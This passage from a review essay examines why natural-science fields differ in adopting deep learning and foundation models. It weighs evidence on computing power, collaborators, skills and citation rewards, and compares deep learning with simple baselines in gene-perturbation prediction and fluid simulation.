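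Trišović and colleagues found that, after adjusting for field and year, papers using a model with ten times as many parameters received about 1.2 times as many citations. Going from 60 million parameters to 70 billion is roughly three tenfold steps, so it would correspond to about 1.7 times as many citations.

But this doesn't show that scientists would be cited more if they switched to larger models. A well-funded laboratory can afford better instruments and more staff as well as larger models, and it may already be well known. Large models are also newer on average, and scientists may use them more on fashionable topics. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

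Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured computing power more directly in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, a study of language-technology research. They extracted the GPUs reported in 13,921 conference papers, multiplied the number of GPUs by the theoretical speed of each, and compared the result with citations after adjusting for year, conference and topic. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations, and adding GPU capability to the statistical model explained just 0.4% more of the variation between papers.

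Only 39% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, so the estimate leaves out the rest. The study also covers only published papers, so it misses any projects that a lack of GPUs prevented. The result therefore suggests that extra hardware does little for the citations of researchers who already have enough to publish, but it doesn't show how many researchers have too little.

### How many AI papers use a supercomputer?

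Another way to test how much AI research depends on large computers is to see how often AI papers acknowledge using one. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025, later revised), Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov searched Scopus, a commercial index of publications, for 203 AI terms and found 5.19 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They then searched acknowledgements for terms such as "supercomputer" and "HPC" (high-performance computing, meaning shared supercomputers or large clusters) and found 227,800 papers, of which 25,160 were also AI papers.

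About 0.5% of the AI papers acknowledged high-performance computing over the whole period, and about 1% did in 2024. Just under 1% of all scientific papers did so that year, so AI papers were hardly more likely to than others. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that much AI research runs on less powerful computers.

The search of acknowledgements missed some papers that used HPC. A language model checked the full texts of publications by registered users of the HPC centres at the universities of Strasbourg and Turin, and found 195 papers at Strasbourg and 21 at Turin that explicitly stated they had used HPC. The search of acknowledgements had found 137 of the Strasbourg papers (70%) and 13 of the Turin papers (62%), with no false positives. If those rates hold elsewhere, the true share of AI papers using HPC in 2024 was about 1.4% to 1.6%.

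Even this figure is probably too low for deep learning, because the list of AI terms includes "virtual reality" and "image processing", which often involve no neural network. Some scientists also use HPC without mentioning it in the paper. And the study deliberately excludes cloud services and laboratories' own GPUs, so a paper that doesn't mention HPC may still have needed expensive hardware. But only a very large error would change the conclusion that most AI papers don't use a supercomputer.

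The few papers that combine AI and high-performance computing are unusually likely to be highly cited. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of them are among the 1% most cited papers of their field and year. In most other disciplines the share is above 2%.

Bianchini and colleagues also tested whether such papers are more novel. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a word that at least five other papers used within the next five years. After adjusting for factors such as the number of authors, their earlier citations and the prestige of the journal, the predicted chance of being novel was about 5% for papers with neither AI nor HPC, 7% to 8% for papers with one of them, and 16% for papers with both. If the two advantages added up, papers with both would have a chance of about 10%.

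This analysis included only papers among the 1% most cited, so it provides no evidence about ordinary papers. The measure may also favour computational work, because people who build a new model or program usually give it a name, which counts as a new word if others use it. When the researchers excluded computer science, the extra advantage of combining AI and HPC was only slightly smaller, though less statistically certain. For papers from China, the extra advantage was much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

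The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causation, since better scientists and elite institutions may have adopted these technologies earlier. Chemists often have to convince a committee that a project is worthwhile before they get supercomputer time, so the projects that get it may have been better than average from the start.

### Fields with supercomputers but few pre-trained models

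Several of the sciences that use supercomputers most have low rates of foundation-model adoption, the opposite of what we would expect if computing power determined adoption. Bianchini and colleagues found that just over three-quarters of the papers that acknowledge high-performance computing (HPC) are in chemistry, physics and astronomy, materials science, engineering, and computer science. Chemistry, physics and materials science have the three lowest adoption rates among the ranked natural sciences. Environmental science and biology have the highest rates, although neither is among the main users of HPC.

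Records of computer use show a similar pattern. *Computational Astrophysics, Data Science & AI/ML in Astronomy* (2025) reports that materials engineering used 265 million processor hours on a network of US academic supercomputers in 2022, more than any other field. Astronomy and planetary science came second with 192 million.

Those hours were on ordinary processors, which are much less useful for deep learning than GPUs. But physicists and chemists use GPUs heavily too. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2025) analysed the work done at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves more than 12,000 researchers funded by the US Department of Energy. GPUs provided most of the computing power of Perlmutter, its main machine at the time.

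More than 30% of NERSC's computing went to density functional theory, a method of approximating how electrons behave in molecules and materials. Another 18% went to nuclear and high-energy physics, mostly to simulate the force that binds quarks together. Many physicists and chemists therefore have access to chips suited to deep learning but use them to solve equations.

Scientists with access to a supercomputer can't necessarily use it for anything they want, though. The operators may have approved their access only for a particular simulation, and Channing and Ghosh note that some HPC centres discourage practices that are routine in machine learning. The physicists who simulate quarks are also mostly different people from those who might want to classify images, so a comparison between whole fields can't show whether the second group has enough computing power. In research on individual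 scientists, local HPC predicts AI adoption in chemistry and medicine but not in other fields.

Computing power cannot by itself explain the ranking. The image models that physicists use most are small enough to run on a laptop, so a lack of supercomputers can hardly be stopping other physicists from using them.

### What hardware academics can get

Surveys of academics' hardware have mostly covered AI researchers, who probably need more computing power than most natural scientists do. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

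Channing and Ghosh cite what appears to be the same satisfaction figure as a finding about scientists in general. But the survey had a small sample, recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so it may not represent even AI researchers well.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 5,889 papers on foundation models from eight computer-science conferences. Among the papers that reported their hardware, the median number of GPUs was also four, and only papers on pre-training used significantly more than others. These numbers are probably too low, because authors often leave out unsuccessful experiments. For 140 papers, the researchers had both the published number of GPUs and the first author's own account, and in 46% of these the published number was lower.

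Four desktop graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each can hold a model of up to 48 billion parameters, or fully fine-tune one of up to 6 billion, not counting working memory. That is far more than most natural scientists currently use. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about access to computing power.

A high average number of GPUs per user can hide how hard it is to get one when needed. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian research institutions, but some of these GPUs belong to particular research groups. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters. Researchers can get access to nine of them with a simple request, while twelve generally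 require a peer-reviewed proposal. A biologist who wants to find out whether a model works at all may not think it worth writing a proposal.

Queues can also be long when a cluster has spare capacity. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored one GPU cluster for ten days. The median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several, yet the cluster was using only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Better scheduling might have helped these users as much as buying more GPUs.

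### Where computing power is the limit

Computing power matters much more to scientists who want to train a large model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several models and calculated how long full training would take. With carefully tuned software, a language model with 1 billion parameters would need 18 days on four data-centre GPUs, which some university laboratories could manage. Without the tuning, it would take 41 days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would need 170 days on the same GPUs, and most of the academics they surveyed could not reserve four GPUs for nearly that long.

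Physicists who want to build a large foundation model for physics face costs on this scale, and may have to work with a company or a national laboratory. Physicists can train small networks on their own data for much less.

Running a model can also take a lot of computing power if a project uses it often enough. Castro-Torres and colleagues' classification of abstracts would have taken about 92 days on four data-centre GPUs. The protein designer David Baker's team has used 1.5 million GPU hours since 2021, according to NERSC. Four GPUs would take about 43 years to provide that many hours. Few protein researchers work on this scale, but those who do cannot rely on their own laboratory's machines.

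Computing power is also unevenly spread between institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities in the top US category for research activity accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. This doesn't prove that other institutions had too little access, because the top universities also employ many of the country's researchers. But a scientist at a small college may have few local alternatives to the national resources. One professor in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey worked at a college with no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

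The differences between countries are larger. Bianchini and colleagues used the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, to estimate each country's capacity. In 2023, four countries had 74% of the total. The study also cites an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in computers designed for AI, and China about 15%. Much of this belongs to companies, so scientists in those countries can't necessarily use it.

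To track inequality between countries over time, they calculated the mean log deviation:

MLD = (1/*N*) · Σ ln(μ / *y*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of countries, *y*ᵢ is the capacity of country *i*, and μ is the average capacity. The index is 0 if all countries have the same capacity. For two countries with capacities of 9 and 1, it is 0.51. The formula can't include a country with no capacity, because it would divide by zero. The data cover only the 56 countries that have had a computer on the list, which leaves out most of the world's poorest countries, so the index understates global inequality.

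The study also found that countries with more supercomputing capacity produce more highly cited, novel papers that combine AI and high-performance computing. This is hard to interpret because the comparison uses national totals, and a large, rich country will have more computing capacity and more papers. Papers per researcher would have been a better measure.

Scientists in poorer countries can lack even modest hardware. Channing and Ghosh cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks, while the rest rely on limited free tools. A laptop would still be enough for many small image models, but not for fine-tuning a large one.

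A national shortage of GPUs doesn't explain why physicists use fewer pre-trained models than biologists in the same country. It could still contribute to differences between fields worldwide if some fields have a larger share of their researchers in poorer countries. Agricultural science and tropical ecology are plausible examples. None of these studies compares fields within countries, so the size of this effect is unclear.

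## How far do skills, collaborators and career rewards explain them?

To use deep learning, a scientist with suitable data and a good enough computer still has to know that a suitable tool exists, be able to use it or find someone who can, and expect the result to be worth the time. Several studies have measured how much these things matter, but most compare scientists within a field. They are better at explaining why one ecologist uses AI and another doesn't than why ecologists use it less than neuroscientists.

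### Who starts using AI

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) make the most detailed comparison in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*. In OpenAlex, they identified 76,344 scientists outside computer science who first used AI between 2012 and 2020. They tried to match each one with a scientist of the same field and cohort who had not used AI, but found matches for only 23,918, or 31%.

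They then analysed the pairs with a conditional logit, a statistical model that tries to tell which member of each pair was the AI user. Each scientist gets a score *S*, a weighted sum of characteristics such as the number of past collaborators of a certain type. The probability that scientist A is the user, and not scientist B, is

*P*(A) = exp(*S*_A) / (exp(*S*_A) + exp(*S*_B))

The software finds the weights that make the actual users as probable as possible. Anything the two scientists share, such as their field, adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

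The table shows how the odds of being the AI user change with the number of past collaborators of each type.

| Past collaborators | 10% more | About three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who had already used AI | +8% | +130% |
| Researchers publishing for the first time | +5% | +80% |
| Computer scientists | +1% | +15% |
| Others from the scientist's own field | −12% | −80% |

The paper's text presents the last column as the effects of having 10% more collaborators. This appears to be a miscalculation, because the paper's coefficients imply the much smaller effects in the middle column.

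Suppose only one of two scientists uses AI, and the two are alike except that one has three times as many past collaborators who have used AI. The one with more such collaborators would be the AI user about 70% of the time. If the difference were instead in the number of computer scientists they had worked with, the figure would be only 53%, barely above chance. By Bianchini and colleagues' own coefficients, then, only ties to people who have already used AI strongly predict adoption, although they write that ties to computer scientists do too.

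The result for first-time authors is more surprising, since senior scientists are supposed to teach junior ones. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that young researchers learn AI at university or online and bring it to their older colleagues. Alternatively, scientists with many new co-authors may run large, well-funded groups, which can try new methods more easily. Kim, Lee and Jee (2025), in *Discovering AI adoption patterns from big academic graph data*, found that the most active adopters are generally in the late early-career to early mid-career stage, though this varies by discipline. These adopters have been publishing for some years, so newcomers may often help with AI projects that slightly older colleagues lead.

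AI users also tended to have worked on more varied topics and to belong to institutions that had highly cited papers and already published a lot of AI research. Local high-performance computing was linked to AI use in only two fields. Chemists who had it were more likely to start using AI, while in medicine it was linked to repeat use but not first use.

### What matching cannot rule out

Matching removes differences between fields and cohorts, but two scientists in the same field can work on very different problems. A chemist who studies proteins has more use for AlphaFold than one who studies batteries, and is also more likely to have worked with people who use AI. Having collaborators who use AI would then predict a chemist's own AI use even if the collaborators had no influence on it.

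Scientists also choose their collaborators. Someone who already wants to try AI may first join a project with people who know it, then publish an AI paper a year or two later. Anyone named on an AI paper counts as a user, including a biologist who supplied tissue samples while a co-author did all the computing. Having past collaborators who use AI therefore makes a scientist more likely to be named on such a paper, even if they learn nothing about AI.

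Another weakness is that the comparison leaves out more than two thirds of the first-time users, for whom it has no match, and they may differ from the rest. For example, many of them may have been so productive that there was no similar scientist who hadn't used AI.

An experiment avoids these problems because chance decides who is exposed to AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers sent AI-generated feedback on a paper to randomly chosen authors. Over the next twelve months, these authors used language models 5.3% more than authors who received none. This increase is relative, so it would raise a usage rate of 20% to about 21%. The effect was larger among authors from groups that usually get little feedback from colleagues. A single exposure to AI can therefore change what scientists do later, though only slightly, and the result may not extend to deep learning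 because training a network is much harder than writing a manuscript with a language model.

### Knowing what a tool could do

Bianchini and colleagues explain the influence of collaborators using Priaulx and Weinel's idea of about-knowledge. About-knowledge is knowing roughly what another field can do and which of one's own problems it might help with. A biologist who knows that software can outline cells after a little correction by hand has about-knowledge of deep learning, even if they can't explain how a network learns. Without it, the biologist would have no reason to look for the software or take a course.

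Researchers could easily get such knowledge from a conversation. A colleague who has used Cellpose on similar images can tell them whether it worked and how long it took, but a computer scientist who has never seen such images may not know. This would explain why past collaborators who had used AI mattered so much more than computer scientists did.

Bianchini and colleagues inferred whether scientists knew about deep learning tools from whom they had worked with, rather than measuring it directly. But a colleague who mentions Cellpose may also install it, lend a GPU or write the code. A better test would be to ask non-users which tools they had heard of, or to tell a random half of them about a tool that fits their data.

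*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), a survey of German researchers by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, found that women used AI less than men, largely because they were less familiar with the tools, not because they had lower ability or more negative beliefs about AI. Women who used the tools found them just as helpful as men did. Channing and Ghosh also note that free computing and storage for scientists often go unused because potential users don't know about them.

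Some scientists have fewer opportunities than others to learn from colleagues. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) maps the collaborations between universities on AI projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Most universities had few partners, and a few universities provided most of the links between otherwise separate groups. A scientist at a poorly connected university may have to learn about new tools from papers.

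### Why many scientists use AI only once

About half of the first-time AI users in Bianchini and colleagues' data had not published another AI paper by 2020, when the data end. The share who gave up is probably smaller, because some may have published another after 2020. AI use was growing quickly, so many scientists must have published their first AI paper in the last few years of the data, which left them little time to publish a second.

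Most characteristics that predicted first use of AI also predicted repeat use, but working with computer scientists was an exception. Past ties to them went with slightly more first use, while having too many of them on the first AI project went with less repeat use. Bianchini and colleagues think that scientists on such projects depend on the specialists instead of learning to do the work themselves, and go back to their old methods when the specialists leave.

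Projects with many computer scientists may also differ from the start. Some may be too difficult for anyone to repeat without help. In others, the computer scientists may have needed a biologist's data to demonstrate a new method, and the biologist may never have planned to use AI again. If the explanation is instead that biologists come to depend on computer scientists, a programme that pays computer scientists to join biology projects could produce many AI papers but few biologists who can use AI.

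One alternative is to train people in both a natural science and AI. Channing and Ghosh describe a fellowship funded by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, that supports about 160 postdoctoral researchers a year at nine universities. Each fellow has a mentor in each field. Channing and Ghosh write that early results suggest such fellowships work better than occasional partnerships, but they give no figures.

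Using a deep learning model now often takes less programming than it once did. Bianchini and colleagues' data end before AlphaFold 2 became public in 2021 and before Cellpose added retraining through its own interface in 2022. Scientists who first used AI after these changes may have returned to it more often than those in the data, and may have needed less help from computer scientists.

### What scientists name as obstacles

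In 2023, *Nature* surveyed more than 1,600 researchers around the world. Bianchini and colleagues report that, among those who had tried AI, 80% said a lack of skills or skilled researchers kept them from using it more, 70% cited a lack of training resources, 50% funding, 35% computing resources and 30% data. Researchers who had never used AI mostly answered that it wasn't useful for their work.

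These answers fit the evidence that computing power and data are not the main obstacles for most scientists. But all the percentages come from people who had already managed to use AI. A scientist with no usable data may never have tried it, and would then be missing from the 30%. The non-users' answer is hard to interpret, because it could come from a scientist whose problem doesn't suit AI or from one who has never heard of the right tool.

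The German survey is larger and more representative. In June 2024, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition invited all employees of two large research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, to take part, and received 6,215 complete responses from researchers. The most common obstacles were legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a lack of suitable tools (16.6%).

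The surveys asked different questions, which may partly explain the apparent fall in the share of researchers citing lack of knowledge as an obstacle, from about 80% to 17%. The German researchers could name only their top two obstacles, so their percentages add up to at most 200%. The percentages for *Nature*'s five obstacles add up to 265%, so some of its respondents must have named more than two. By 2024, many researchers were probably also thinking of chatbots, which need less skill than training a network and raise more legal questions about confidential text.

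The German survey also tested prompting skill directly. Researchers saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. The institute ran each prompt ten times and counted it as successful if the model gave the right answer, or suggested uploading the picture, at least once. Only 21% succeeded. Researchers who had received training did much better, although people who sign up for training may already have been better at prompting.

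Lack of training is a common complaint elsewhere too. In a 2024 survey of nearly 5,000 researchers by the publisher Wiley, 63% named a lack of clear guidance and training as a barrier, according to eWeek. Only 35% of researchers at companies told the publisher Elsevier that they had received adequate training, Lab Manager reports. Lack of programming skill may matter less as coding agents spread, though only 20% of the social scientists in an early 2026 survey had adopted them, according to PolicyViz (2026).

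Few surveys compare fields. Ithaka S+R, which surveyed biomedical researchers, found little published research on how AI adoption differs by discipline. *AI Usage By Researchers Varies Depending on Their Career Phase* (Shein, 2025) reports that in the Wiley survey, 44% of researchers in computer science and 38% in medicine were inclined to adopt AI early, while life scientists were less inclined. Yet 1.7% of biology papers use foundation models, compared with 1.0% of medical papers. Enthusiasm for AI in general is evidently a poor guide to how often a field uses deep learning as a research method.

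The kind of work scientists do may be a better guide. In the Horizons interview *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, Marina Chugunova, the German study's lead author, divides researchers into managers, analysts and "doers", who carry out manual and technical tasks. The doers were the most sceptical of AI, which doesn't surprise her because AI offers them little. A field with many doers would then use AI less even if everyone in it had excellent training. Laboratory chemistry and field ecology are plausible examples, but the institute's summary doesn't break the results down by field.

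### Credit, standards of success and teaching

In a 2026 paper in the journal *Patterns*, Channing and Ghosh argue that social and institutional factors are often the main constraints on AI in science. They support this with published research and case studies, not new data. Three parts of their argument concern careers and skills.

They argue that universities give too little credit for work on data and software when they hire and promote scientists. A good dataset can support a line of research for decades, they write, while most models are soon replaced by slightly better ones. A young scientist who spends a year cleaning up a field's data may therefore help many colleagues but lose a job to someone who spent the year writing papers.

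This is a plausible reason why many fields have poor data, but Channing and Ghosh don't measure how much credit such work gets or whether it varies between fields. Some models also stay in use longer than they suggest, since physicists still use image networks from 2014 and 2015. And structural biologists built the Protein Data Bank within the same academic system, so low credit doesn't always prevent good shared data.

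Good shared data don't always lead to heavy use of pre-trained foundation models either. Channing and Ghosh praise the Materials Project, a free database launched in 2011 that covers the computed properties of more than 154,000 materials and has over 600,000 registered users. Yet materials science has one of the lowest rates of foundation-model adoption in the natural sciences. The field might use AI even less without the database, and some of its scientists probably train their own networks on the data.

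The second part of the argument is that AI researchers and natural scientists judge success differently. An AI researcher may be satisfied when a model scores well on a benchmark, while a scientist usually wants to know why something happens. Channing and Ghosh give the example of a model that predicted planets' paths accurately without learning Newton's law of gravitation. A physicist could reasonably decide that such a model adds nothing to physics.

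The need for explanations doesn't seem to be a major obstacle to using deep learning. If it were, we would expect little AI in physics and chemistry, where explanations often take the form of mechanisms and equations. Both fields have low rates of foundation-model adoption, but they rank above most of the life and health sciences in Castro-Torres and colleagues' broader count of AI methods. Much of what scientists use deep learning for also doesn't require the model to explain anything. For example, a biologist can use it to outline cells accurately, then look for an explanation with ordinary statistics.

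The third part is about teaching. Channing and Ghosh find that scientists often have no training in machine learning, and that machine-learning researchers who want to work on biology, chemistry or physics lack introductions for people with technical skills but no knowledge of the subject. Each side then struggles to see what the other could contribute, which is the same problem as a lack of about-knowledge. This part has the most support from other sources, because researchers in several surveys complain about skills and training. But more teaching may not by itself lead to more use of deep learning.

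The claim that social causes come first is hard to test because Channing and Ghosh define them so broadly. They count even fragmented data as a social problem, and they accept that social and technical barriers are inseparable in practice. By this definition, almost any shortage that people could have prevented is social. But they also list features that make a problem suitable for AI, including large, systematic datasets, repeatable experiments and clear measures of success. Better career rewards could help to create some of these, but they wouldn't change how often some events occur, such as a red squirrel passing a camera.

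Both authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models and 500,000 datasets. They declare this interest, discuss public and academic alternatives, and write that they don't favour any platform. The company would still benefit if scientists accepted that sharing models and data should be a priority, so independent evidence for the argument would be valuable.

### Do scientists gain from using AI?

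Scientists might avoid AI because their field doesn't reward it. Tan, Chen and Bu (*Translating AI into scientific impact*, 2026) studied citations to 12.8 million papers outside computer science from 360 institutions. They found that papers citing at least one AI paper received 6.5% more citations within five years than papers citing none, after adjusting for field, year, team size and several other factors.

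The citation reward varied between fields. In engineering, philosophy and sociology, papers that cited any AI research received more citations, while in several other fields they received fewer. Papers with a larger share of AI research among their references usually received more citations, but in engineering, economics and materials science they received fewer.

The result for materials science fits its low use of foundation models. But engineering shows the same negative pattern, and its adoption rate (4.3%) is higher than that of any natural science in Trišović and colleagues' ranking. Citation rewards don't predict adoption well, at least in this comparison. Tan and colleagues measured citations of AI research rather than use of AI, so they would not count a materials science paper that uses a model but cites only an earlier materials paper.

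Career stage made a small difference. Tan and colleagues conclude that senior scientists gain more from citing AI research at all, while junior scientists gain more from citing it intensively. Based on their coefficients, the junior scientists' advantage rarely outweighs the senior scientists' advantage. If 10 of a paper's 50 references are to AI research, its gain over a paper that cites none is about 9% when the first author is in the first five years of a career and 11% when the first author is senior. Junior authors gain more only when over about 44% of the references are to AI papers.

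The young researchers who may be bringing AI into their fields seem to gain slightly less from it in citations than senior researchers do. The difference is probably too small to affect many decisions, and citations are only one part of a career. Hiring committees may value a skill that is rare among candidates, or they may doubt that someone who mostly trains neural networks is really a chemist.

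AI papers also score well on measures of novelty. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that they were 16 percentage points more likely than other papers in the same field and year to be in the top 10% for unusual combinations of knowledge. Some of this difference may be automatic, because a geology paper that uses a neural network combines geology with computer science even if its geological ideas are not new.

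Tan and colleagues found that institutions with intermediate strength in AI gained the most. They suggest that these institutions know enough to use AI well but still write for readers in other fields, while the strongest AI institutions write more for AI researchers. However, all 360 institutions in the study had appeared in a ranking of AI research for at least eight years, so it does not cover universities with little AI research, where skilled colleagues are probably scarcest.

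### From scientists to fields

In Bianchini and colleagues' comparison, both members of each pair come from the same field, so the effect of the field cancels out of the formula. The comparison therefore can't directly explain why biology uses more foundation models than physics. Collaborators could still explain part of the gap if biologists have more colleagues who use AI than physicists do.

Biology's adoption rate is 3.4 times that of physics, and a rough calculation suggests that collaborators with AI experience could explain much of the gap. If biologists had three times as many such past collaborators as physicists, and if those collaborators caused the higher odds of adoption, biologists would be about 2.3 times as likely to adopt AI. But nobody seems to have compared fields this way, and the comparison would be partly circular, because a field where few people use AI has few experienced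 colleagues to learn from.

Collaborators are therefore more likely to widen a gap than to create it. AlphaFold gave many biologists a reason to try AI, and they could tell colleagues what it was good for. A field without such a tool would have fewer people to recommend a useful model when one appeared, so it could stay behind for years after the original cause of the gap had gone.

Skills are a poor explanation for physics. Many physicists already write their own software, and they customize the foundation models they adopt far more often than chemists do. Skills may matter more in chemistry, where scientists may have adopted AlphaFold so quickly partly because running it requires little knowledge of machine learning. A lack of that knowledge could be keeping other chemists from using models that need fine-tuning, but it is just as possible that no good models exist for their problems.

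Resistance from senior scientists doesn't explain the ranking well either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that senior scientists in every field were less willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses. The drop was steepest in the social sciences. Once the analysis allowed the effect of seniority to vary by field, the remaining differences between fields disappeared. Kim and colleagues found that early-career and senior researchers share a good deal of interest in AI in materials science, chemistry and physics, the three natural sciences with the lowest foundation-model rates.

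## When is low use a sound choice and when is it an unmet need?

Scientists who have never used AI mostly say it isn't useful for their work. Shortages of data, computing power and skills only partly explain the differences between fields, so some of these scientists may be right. A simpler method may do as well as deep learning, or a well-tested theory may already answer their questions. Some scientists are looking for a cause, which an accurate prediction doesn't identify, and others can't tolerate the errors deep learning would make.

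Tests that compare deep learning with simple methods on the same problem provide the best evidence, and deep learning sometimes does surprisingly badly.

### Predicting the effects of genes

Biologists often change the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A cell's 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, too many to test, so a model that predicted the results would be very useful.

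Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models on this problem. They used data from an experiment that raised the activity of genes in cancer cells, 100 individually and 124 in pairs. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs and asked the models' developers to check their code.

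They compared the models with a formula that just adds up the effects of the two genes:

prediction = *y*ᴬ + *y*ᴮ − *y*⁰

Here *y*ᴬ and *y*ᴮ are the measurements after raising the activity of gene A or gene B alone, and *y*⁰ is the measurement in untreated cells. The measurements are logarithms, so if raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and raising gene B triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold increase when both are raised. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

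The formula does well because most genes don't interact. Only about 4% of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000) differed clearly from the sum of the separate effects. A complex model would be most useful for finding these exceptions, but none of the seven was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

Some of the models can also predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. The most accurate method was a linear model pre-trained on another experiment of the same kind. Pre-training therefore helped, but only when the data closely matched the task.

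Other groups found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models on data from ten experiments.

Some researchers blame the way these tests score predictions. Most genes barely respond in a typical experiment, so a model that predicts no change can score very well. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and measured gene activity on most datasets, with little difference between models. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compared 13 measures on 14 datasets.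 On the measures that reliably separate good predictions from uninformative ones, deep learning beat the average and the linear model, and in some cases the additive formula too.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* may reconcile these results. It found that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases and do poorly on about 30%. In the difficult cases, deep-learning models were better than the baselines at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Part of this advantage may come from how the cases were selected, because any other method will tend to look good on cases chosen because the baselines failed.

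Newer models have not consistently beaten simpler methods. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a model that came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. In one type of cell, all five deep-learning models had errors at least ten times as large as those from using the average of untreated cells as the prediction. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports that a linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, against 0.460 for the best deep-learning model. But that linear model used gene descriptions produced by a language model, so a biologist who chose it would still be relying on deep learning.

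A biologist who skips these models today is probably making a reasonable choice for most gene pairs. AlphaFold is very successful in the same science, so whether deep learning is worth using depends much more on the problem than on the field.

### Solving equations that already work

Physicists often have equations that describe their subject very accurately. They don't need a neural network to discover the equations for the flow of air or water, but a network might solve them faster than standard software does.

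In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 papers that both used machine learning to solve fluid equations and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) made an unfair comparison.

Some papers compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise standard solver. But a standard solver also runs faster if it is set to give a rougher answer. Halving the resolution of a two-dimensional simulation in both directions leaves a quarter as many grid cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the simulation runs about eight times faster. A fair test therefore compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Other papers used a standard method that was far from the best available for the problem.

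McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a network reported to be 24 times faster was 10 times slower. In another, a claimed thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold, which would still be useful. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so this proportion may not hold for the whole literature.

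They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. Among 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones. They then looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly. Experts know these networks are slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem, but only 8% of the papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

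A network that is faster than the standard solver in a fair comparison may still not save time overall, because someone has to produce its training data and train it. Suppose a group runs 1,000 ordinary simulations for training data, and the training takes as long as another 500. If the network is seven times faster than the solver, the group recovers that time after 1,750 further simulations. If it is 1,000 times faster, the group still needs about 1,500. A group that needs only 200 simulations would finish sooner with the standard solver.

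This supports low use of deep learning for solving well-understood equations, but not for physics in general. McGreivy and Hakim left out weather and climate models, as well as problems where scientists work backwards from measurements to unknown causes. Their search also ended in April 2023.

### Causes and costly errors

A good prediction doesn't always answer a scientist's question. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a test of whether models built to predict the effects of changing a gene could identify which change had caused an observed effect. The models did little better than chance. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease would learn little from them, even if their predictions of effects were excellent.

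Whether a network is useful also depends on the consequences of its errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 compounds have a useful property, and a network detects 90% of these but also wrongly selects 5% of the others. It will select 585 compounds, of which 495 (85%) are useless. A chemist who can test compounds cheaply would still benefit, because 585 tests would find 90 useful ones, but a chemist who has to spend a year on each compound would need a much more accurate model.

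### How data leakage inflates results

Scientists also have reason to be cautious about reports that deep learning worked well in another field, because many such results overstate how well the model performs. A common cause is data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines this as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the answer it should predict, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

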